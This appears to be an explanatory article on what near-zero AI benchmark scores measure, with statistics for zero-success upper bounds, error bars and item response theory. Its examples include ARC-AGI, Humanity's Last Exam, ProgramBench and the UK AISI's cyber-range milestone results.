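# Near-zero benchmark scores and sudden jumps: what AI test scores measure at the bottom of the scale

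## What a benchmark score is, and where it stops measuring

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. New benchmarks often start with every system scoring at or near zero, and some systems then approach the maximum within months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, the leading systems scored below 1% in March 2026, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% under one of two test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It is unclear what the earlier low scores measured.

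### From answers to a score

A task gives a system some input and defines what counts as success. A metric is the formula that turns the system's answers or actions into a number. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into three choices: which tasks to give, how to score each one, and how to combine the results. Usually, the system attempts every task and gets a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. Its score is the average of these results, called its accuracy. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a system that solves 7 has an accuracy of 3.5%, and the lowest possible accuracy above zero is 0.5%.

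Strictly, the 3.5% describes only those 200 tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions. A reliable difference between two systems on the fixed set may therefore not be reliable across the wider population.

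Scoring each task 1 or 0 also discards information. Suppose a system has to arrange a work trip: find a train, book a hotel under a price limit, put both in a calendar, write to the host and file an expense form. All-or-nothing scoring gives it a 1 only if all five parts are right, while partial credit gives it a fifth of a point for each correct part.

| Parts done correctly | All-or-nothing score | Partial-credit score |
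|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a system that improves from completing no parts to completing four gains no points, and completing the fifth earns all 100. This makes sense for someone who needs the whole trip arranged, but not for someone who wants to know how close systems are getting. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Its example is a customer-support system that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund, which is still better than one that fails at the start.

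Other metrics differ more from a simple count of solved tasks. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a human needs and squares the ratio, so a score of 0.5% does not mean the system finished one game in 200.

Scores also depend on chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run several attempts. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance over ten attempts and a 63% chance over a hundred. Requiring all k attempts to succeed lowers the score instead. Anthropic calculates that a system with a 75% success rate per attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three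 times in a row.

A benchmark tests a model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the grading and the harness changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. One model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after OpenAI changed only how the harness handled the model's memory.

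### Underlying ability and the S-shaped curve

Researchers usually care about a score as a sign of something they can't observe directly. This is the system's underlying ability, which they model as a position on a line. The standard tool comes from educational testing and goes by the name of item response theory. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces its basic formulas to Rasch (1960) and Lord (1980), and treats language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the exam. Hofmann and colleagues use a version with two numbers per task:

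P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) defines the last two plainly. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a system passes half the time, and discrimination is how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. The resulting logistic curve has the shape of a stretched S. With a set to 1, equal steps in ability have very unequal effects:

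| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | – |
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 points |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1.6 points |

This is because the slope of the curve is a·p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.005 at p = 0.5%. Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much a task reveals about a system's ability, equals a²·p(1 − p), so a task that a system passes half the time provides about fifty times as much information as an equally discriminating task that it passes once in 200 attempts. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving through training and found that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, shifted from very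 easy ones at the beginning to very difficult ones at the end.

A benchmark's curve is the average of many such curves, one for each task, so its shape depends on how the tasks' difficulties are distributed. If every task has difficulty 0, a system that climbs from ability −1 to ability 1 raises its score from 27% to 73%. If half the tasks have difficulty −3 and the other half have difficulty 3, the same climb raises the score from 45% to 55%. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines how sudden progress will look.

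For a single task, taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Under the formula above, the log-odds equal a(θ − b), so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds.

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Going from 0.5% to 5% is a gain of 4.5 percentage points, or 2.35 units of log-odds. Going from 5% to 50% is a gain of ten times as many points but only 2.94 units. Log-odds magnify differences near zero, including those due to luck. On a 200-task benchmark, one extra success can raise a score from 0.5% to 1%, which adds 0.7 units, while one extra success at 50% adds only 0.02. A score of exactly zero has no finite log-odds.

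Experiments can partly show how far to trust the single line. Hofmann and colleagues got better results by giving each system one ability per benchmark than by giving it several per benchmark or one across all six. This supports the simple model for question-and-answer tests like theirs. Other work has found it too simple in places. On all eight of its benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* rejects the assumption that all tasks separate stronger from weaker systems equally well, and the LSIRM paper adds a term for how well a given model suits a given question. Questions that are hard for people also need not be hard for machines. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers had assigned and the difficulty for 22 language models. Ability on this scale also has no natural zero or unit. The logistic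 curve is a useful assumption about how ability relates to success, and nobody has measured that relationship independently.

### The floor and saturation

The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve is the benchmark's floor, where systems of different ability get nearly the same score. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, are sets of static grid puzzles that illustrate this. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists seven systems that scored between 17% and 56% on ARC-AGI-1 but between 0.9% and 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, at the settings tested, were 18.5 points apart on the older benchmark and tied at 3.0% on the newer one. According to the paper, scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 are generally not meaningful, since lucky pattern matches can produce them. That threshold is based on its makers' experience with the benchmark, so it doesn't necessarily apply to others.

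Some tests have a floor above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 25%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a version of the logistic formula that accounts for this with a guessing parameter c: P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). For very weak systems, the curve levels off at c.

The same flattening produces saturation at the top of the scale. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest score anyone has observed or could expect. Their test compares the gap between the best and fifth-best systems with the noise in the scores. By that standard, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied showed saturation. They call it stagnation when the top systems bunch together well short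 of the ceiling, and they warn against taking a cluster of low scores as a sign of mastery. A stagnant benchmark can start to separate systems again when a new kind of model arrives.

Anthropic observes that large improvements look small near saturation, because only the hardest tasks remain unsolved. The logistic curve implies that large improvements also look small near the floor.

### Token probabilities and training loss

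A language model's answers can be measured more finely than right or wrong, because the model generates text using probabilities. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before.

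Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. Training loss measures the model's prediction error. It is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if p is one half, 2.3 if p is a tenth and 4.6 if p is a hundredth. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 10 matches the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, grows with the size of the model and the quantity of text. Larger runs usually reach a lower loss, so researchers often plot benchmark scores against compute or loss instead of date.

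In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore get very different scores on a benchmark.

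A model's probabilities can change while its score stays the same. For example, a model that always outputs its most probable token might be tested on a question whose correct answer is a single token. During training, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.1% to 1% and then to 20%, while one wrong token stays at 40%. The model gets the question wrong every time, although its loss on the correct answer has dropped from 6.9 to 1.6. The score goes from 0 to 1 once the correct token becomes more probable than the wrong one.

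### Low scores and later jumps

A near-zero benchmark score can carry very little information about the system that earned it. Suppose two systems face 100 equally difficult tasks, and their abilities lie 9 and 5 units below that difficulty. Their chances of solving each task are 0.012% and 0.67%, respectively. Even the stronger system solves less than one task on average, and about half the time both score zero, which hides the four-unit difference in their abilities.

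The other question is whether a later jump comes from the system or the formula. A system that goes from 2 units below the difficulty to 2 units above it also gains four units, and its score rises from 12% to 88%. That rise alone might look like a breakthrough, but ability could have been growing at a constant pace. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because even if partial credit or token probabilities showed that systems at the floor had been improving steadily, one of them could still make a real leap afterwards. Scores can also rise because someone changed the harness while the model and the formula stayed the same.

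## What a score of zero can and cannot tell

Systems of very different ability can all score zero on a hard benchmark, but a zero is still evidence against higher success rates. Suppose a system solves each task independently with probability p. It then fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. On 200 tasks, a system with a 5% success rate would score zero about once in 28,500 tests, while a system with a 1% success rate would do so about 13% of the time. A zero on 200 tasks therefore makes a 5% success rate very hard to believe, but 1% remains plausible.

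Statisticians usually draw the line at the success rate for which n straight failures would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Someone who always sets the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 25.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
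| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 of 200 | 1.5% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |

Beyond about 30 trials, 3/n is a good shortcut, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

Ten failed runs at one task give an upper bound on a system's success rate for that task only. The bound is loose, because a system that solves the task 20% of the time will still fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time. Five runs at each of 200 tasks are not equivalent to 1,000 independent trials, because a system that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

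The bound also sets only an upper limit on ability. If all 200 tasks are equally difficult and follow the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, a success rate below 1.5% means the system's ability is at least 4.2 units below the tasks' difficulty, but it could be 5 units below or 50.

### Why the usual error bars vanish

Most error bars on benchmark scores rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution. For an observed score s on n tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of s. At s = 0 the standard error is also 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true success rate is still uncertain. With one success in 200 tasks, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, although a success rate can't be negative.

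In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. They also simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, normal intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

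That shortfall looks mild because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It is much worse near 0%. A system with a true success rate of 0.5% scores zero on 200 tasks 37% of the time, and each time the interval shrinks to zero width and misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate success rate p instead of from the observed score. It includes every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. For zero successes, that means every p up to 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 1.9% for 0 of 200. This is slightly higher than the 1.5% in the table because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

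Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely and updates on the results. They consider the exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which produces the formula above in its one-sided form, too cautious for general use. But there is a good case for the exact bound when the score is zero. The one-sided Wilson bound for 0 of 200 is 1.3%, but a system with a true rate of 1.4% would score zero about 6% of the time, more than the intended 5%. The Bayesian upper limit is 1.5%, practically the same as the exact one. Their sample code for the Bayesian interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so after 200 failures the interval starts at 0.01% and excludes a true rate of zero, which a one-sided limit would include.

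### Telling weak systems apart

Suppose one system solves 0.5% of tasks and another solves 1%. On a 200-task benchmark, the first averages one success and the second averages two. The better system scores higher about 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time, and scores lower 18% of the time.

To detect the difference reliably takes far more tasks. With the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference), the number of tasks per system is approximately

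n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Telling apart two systems that solve 0.5% and 1% of tasks takes about 4,700 tasks. Giving both systems the same tasks can help, because then only the tasks on which their results differ matter. In the best case, where the better system solves everything the worse one solves, about 1,600 tasks are enough, which is still more than most benchmarks have.

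The same gap in ability is much easier to detect in the middle of the scale. Going from 0.5% to 1% adds 0.7 units of log-odds, and so does going from 41% to 59%. By the same formula, about 120 tasks are enough to distinguish 41% from 59%.

Item response theory explains the difference. Let x be 1 if the system solves a task and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of the result, which measures how well a given ability θ accounts for it, is x·ln(p) + (1 − x)·ln(1 − p). On the logistic curve, p changes with ability at the rate a·p(1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to θ therefore leaves something very simple:

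a(x − p)

The pull of one result on the estimate of ability averages zero, and its variance, a²·p(1 − p), is the Fisher information. Here p is the chance of solving the task, and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. At p = 1%, this information is about 25 times smaller than at p = 50%. With a = 1, two hundred tasks at p = 50% give an estimate of ability with a standard error of 0.14 units. Matching that precision at p = 1% would take about 5,000 tasks.

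With p at 1%, the expression a(x − p) means that a failure lowers the estimate by 0.01a and a success raises it by 0.99a, so one success counts as much as 99 failures. Near the bottom of the scale, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a few successes, and it matters a great deal whether those successes reflect the system's ability.

### Lucky guesses, wrong answer keys and shortcuts

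Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in over a hundred academic subjects. About 24% of them are multiple-choice with at least five options (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A program that guessed at random on these and left the rest blank could therefore average up to 4.8%. Four of the eight models in the paper's main results scored lower: GPT-4o (2.7%), Grok 2 (3.0%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (4.6%). Phan and colleagues caution that small changes close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

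Guessing also makes the remaining results less informative. If a system would solve a question 1% of the time when writing the answer itself, offering four options raises its success rate to about 26%, but most of those successes are luck. Under the logistic formula with a guessing parameter, the question then provides about 1/34 as much information as it did without the options.

Wrong answer keys usually lower scores, since a system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. In an audit of Humanity's Last Exam before its release, experts disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, even after the question writers had a chance to respond. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later reviewed the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions corrected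 only the explanation. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

A 7-point correction is larger than the scores of five of the eight models in the original results. The correction may be somewhat too large. Although human experts made the final decisions, the Alibaba team used models' answers to help find errors and propose repairs, which could favour answers that models tend to give.

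A system can also earn real successes by a method that the benchmark's makers didn't mean to reward. This happened on ARC-AGI-1. In its 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but between them the entries solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through large numbers of candidate programs. The makers of ARC-AGI-2 tried to design such tasks out. Their paper gives scores for May 2025, shown here from the lowest on ARC-AGI-2 to the highest:

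| System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 0.9% | 21.2% |
| o1-pro (low) | 0.9% | 23.3% |
| Icecuber, 2020 competition entry | 1.6% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 2.4% | 41.8% |
| ARChitects, 2024 competition entry | 2.5% | 56.0% |
| o3 (medium) | 3.0% | 53.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 3.0% | 34.5% |

On ARC-AGI-2, Icecuber, which relies on program search, scored higher than o1-pro, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Hardly anyone would conclude that Icecuber was better at reasoning. Results like this are why *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as generally not meaningful.

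The sample size independently supports the rule. The set behind these scores has 120 tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, so one task is worth about 0.8 points and the table spans roughly one to four solved tasks. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 4.6% for one success in 120 and 0.9% to 7.1% for three. A score of 5% is six tasks, which is also the smallest number of successes that Fisher's exact test, a standard and rather cautious way to compare two proportions, can distinguish from another system's zero on 120 tasks. On a benchmark with 1,000 tasks, the same test could separate scores well below 5%, although shortcuts would remain a problem at any size.

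### Tasks that models had to fail

Some benchmarks start near zero partly because their makers removed tasks that models could solve. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question that required a written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this check and went to human reviewers. Phan and colleagues describe the resulting low scores as "partially by design". ZeroBench, a set of visual reasoning questions, used the same approach to reach a starting score of zero.

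A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions. A model always solves 300 of them, solves another 100 half the time, and never solves the other 600. Its accuracy on the full set is 35%. The contributors run it once and discard every question it gets right, which leaves about 650. On a second run, it solves about 25 of those, or 3.8%. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the 3.8% would badly underestimate how much of the subject the model has mastered.

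A score of zero that results from such a filter gives no upper bound on a model's success rate. If the contributors drop every question the model solved, it scores zero on the rest whatever its ability, so the formula for zero successes doesn't apply. Testing the model requires a fresh run. On Humanity's Last Exam, fresh runs produced scores above zero even for models that the contributors had used as filters, including 8.0% for OpenAI's o1. Comparing those models with others is still somewhat unfair, because the contributors removed questions that the filter models solved but kept questions that only other models could solve.

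Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep faulty ones. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong key and no model had matched one, at least 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, would have been faulty. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate. People reviewed the questions afterwards, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if it would take them more than five minutes.

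Scores that are low for this reason can rise quickly, because many of the questions are only slightly too hard for the models used to select them. In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported a score of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam for Gemini 3 Deep Think. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 48.4% for an updated version.

### The argument over ARC-AGI-2's low scores

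In spring 2025, the first results on ARC-AGI-2 set off an argument in online forums. Some commentators took them as clear evidence that the leading models lacked general intelligence, because ordinary people could solve the puzzles and the models almost never could. They held that a low score ruled out general intelligence, even though a high score would not prove it. They also pointed out that successive generations of models had stayed at the bottom of the scale, and concluded that human-level AI was unlikely by 2030.

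Others replied that the makers of new benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, so a low score a few weeks after release provides little new information. Anyone who had used the models already knew that they were better at some things than others. The sceptics answered that general intelligence is supposed to mean coping with unfamiliar kinds of problems, so a model that first needs practice on the format has failed to show it.

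The two camps also disagreed about whether scores had stayed flat near zero or multiplied within a year. Under the 5% rule, the scores supported neither reading. The difference between 0.9% and 3.0% was about three tasks.

Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. The later figures come from ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year, Google's two announcements and ARC Prize's current leaderboard.

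| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 and o3-mini | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, with code execution | 45.1% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

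Human scores depend on the counting method. In the makers' tests, participants solved 66% of all the test grids they attempted, or 75% of attempts when averaged by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks in the set used for the leaderboard. The updated Deep Think scored above all three figures nine months after the best models scored 3%.

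The sceptics were right that the models of May 2025 failed puzzles that typically took people two or three minutes, but wrong about the pace of progress. Reasoning models reached 84.6% within a year, which shouldn't have happened if the low scores had reflected a deep obstacle that only a scientific breakthrough could remove. Results on the earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, had already given reason to doubt such inferences. In early 2024, after developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in four years, the best score was about 34%. At the end of that year, a preview of o3 reached 88%.

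The other camp was right that the first scores did little to predict the next ones, but it explained low scores as a result of how tasks were selected, which fits ARC-AGI-2 only loosely. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam tested each question on models and kept the ones the models failed, whereas ARC-AGI-2's makers kept a task if at least two people could solve it. They did want puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI, and they designed against brute-force search, so they selected the type of task more than the individual tasks. If selection explained every low score on a new benchmark, no low score could ever be evidence that models lack something, and surely some should count as evidence for the sceptics' view.

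Sceptics can still argue that part of the rise in scores reflects familiarity with ARC instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its written reasoning, matched numbers to the right ARC colours although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Official scoring uses hidden tasks, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers, but practice with the format may have helped, and ARC Prize doesn't know how much. But if familiarity with the format matters that much, then unfamiliarity caused part of the original failure, and the low scores were weaker evidence of a general lack of intelligence than the sceptics believed.

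### An upper bound under stated conditions

A zero is most useful when someone needs to know what a system can't do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Some safety cases rest on the claim that the system could not carry out a certain harmful task even if it tried. The central number is then the upper bound on the success rate given zero successes, and the argument depends on the conditions under which the developer obtained it.

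How much we can learn from a score of zero depends partly on the number of attempts. Two hundred failed runs at a task are still consistent with a success rate of 1.5% per run. At that rate, someone who can try 100 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A zero from 200 runs is therefore weak evidence of safety if a single success would be disastrous.

Scores also depend on the harness and the budget. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without replacing the underlying model, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 88.3% for that model at its "high" reasoning setting and 90.4% at "max". These differences are far above the floor, but a low score can depend on the same choices, so a developer who tests only a cheap setup has found a limit only for that setup. The limit also assumes that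 the system performed at its full ability, and it no longer applies when a new model replaces the one tested.

Finally, the tasks have to resemble the harm in question, especially in difficulty. Suppose a system fails 200 equally hard tasks, so that its success rate on them is below 1.5%. On a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, its success rate could still be as high as 10% on tasks two units easier, and 45% on tasks four units easier. Failing a benchmark of extremely hard problems is therefore poor evidence that a system can't do something moderately hard. If the harmful task is instead two units harder than the 200 that the system failed, the upper bound on its success rate falls to 0.2%, as long as the curve still holds at that difficulty. Developers who want to demonstrate inability therefore learn more from failures on easier tasks than from a zero on the hardest ones.

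## Measuring ability when no task is fully solved

If a system fails all 200 tasks it is given, evaluators can put an upper limit on its success rate but no lower limit on its ability. To compare systems that all score zero, they need a more sensitive measure than whether each task was solved. They can grade the parts of each attempt, run thousands more attempts, measure the probability a model gives to the right answer, train weaker models on similar problems, or switch to easier tasks. None of these methods measures full success directly, so their usefulness depends on how closely their results correlate with it.

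### Partial credit

ProgramBench, a benchmark from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, tests whether a model can rebuild a program without seeing its code. The model gets a working copy of the program and its user documentation, and must write new source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. It can run the original to see what it does, but it has no internet access and is limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. The 200 programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, and include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

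In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run each original program on many inputs and turn the observed behaviour into tests. They discarded any test that the original did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program passed, since a program that does nothing should earn no credit. This left 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per program. The models have no access to the tests, and a task counts as resolved only if the rebuilt program passes all of them.

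In May 2026, all nine models that the team tested scored 0%. The team also counted the tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests:

| Model | All tests passed | At least 95% of tests passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | $1.51 |
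| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | $0.33 |
| Four smaller models | 0% | 0% | $0.03 to $0.80 |

The 95% rule is still close to all-or-nothing scoring, and six of the nine models are at its floor too. Opus 4.7 scores 3.0%, or six tasks, which is just enough to distinguish it statistically from a model that passes none. The project's leaderboard lists 1.0% for Sonnet 4.6 instead of 1.6%, a difference of about one task.

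The share of tests passed is much more informative. It differed widely between models that had all resolved no tasks. Every model also scored higher on small command-line tools such as fzf than on FFmpeg or PHP, and the order of programs from easiest to hardest was largely the same across models. That consistency is some evidence that the partial scores reflect real difficulty and not just noise.

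Partial scores can also show how changing the test conditions affects models' performance. When Yang and colleagues made the models use a different programming language from the original's, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped noticeably, while those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%. An all-or-nothing score would have shown no effect if every model had resolved no tasks under both conditions.

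Yang and colleagues warn, however, that the share of tests passed is meaningful only for comparing models. Even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and the share doesn't reliably match how much of the program works. Suppose a rebuilt database answers every query correctly but loses all its data when someone closes the file. If only 10 of its 1,000 tests reopen a file, it scores 99% despite being useless. Conversely, a misplaced space in the output might cause hundreds of tests to fail but take only a minute to fix.

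The first full solution came within days. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's makers, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one of the 200 tasks, a score of 0.5%, at both its "high" and "extra high" reasoning settings. It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. Lieret added that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was significantly better than Opus 4.7 at the same setting on every metric.

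The number of nearly complete tasks would have been a poor guide to which company's model would fully solve one first. Claude models accounted for all of them, and GPT-5.4 had none. But the team ran the nine models at their makers' default settings, which led to very different levels of effort. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per task, compared with 93 for Opus 4.7 and 475 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored low mostly because it stopped early. Partial credit makes scores finer, but it still measures a model at only one level of effort.

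### Sub-questions and milestones

Some tasks have no natural parts to grade, so their makers have to write some. ZeroBench has 100 main visual questions, which its makers selected so that leading models would fail. Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues tested 20 models in *ZeroBench* (2025), and all of them scored zero on these questions. The benchmark also includes 334 easier sub-questions, which mostly correspond to steps towards the main answers. The best model answered about a quarter of these correctly.

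The two results are consistent. If a main question takes three steps and a model gets each right a quarter of the time, it gets all three right 1.6% of the time, and it would score zero on 100 such questions about one time in five. This calculation probably overestimates how well models would do on main questions, because they have to find the steps themselves instead of being given each one as a sub-question.

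The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses milestones for much longer tasks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, has a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May for GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The step average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

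| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |

The step counts gave some warning of a full completion. Before Mythos Preview, every model had zero full completions, which would have been consistent with all of them being hopeless at the task. The step count of 16 for Opus 4.6 showed that it was getting halfway. Anyone who followed the step counts had good reason to think that a full completion was not far off, but could not tell from them whether it would take two months or two years.

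The averages also don't show which attempts produced the improvement. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three full completions account for 96 of these, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the seven failed attempts, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6. The improvement came largely from attempts that got past the difficult middle part and then went all the way to the end. A model can therefore go from no completions to several without much change in its failed attempts.

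The number of steps a model completes also depends on its token budget. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those, so a model that is halfway through the steps may not be halfway through the milestones.

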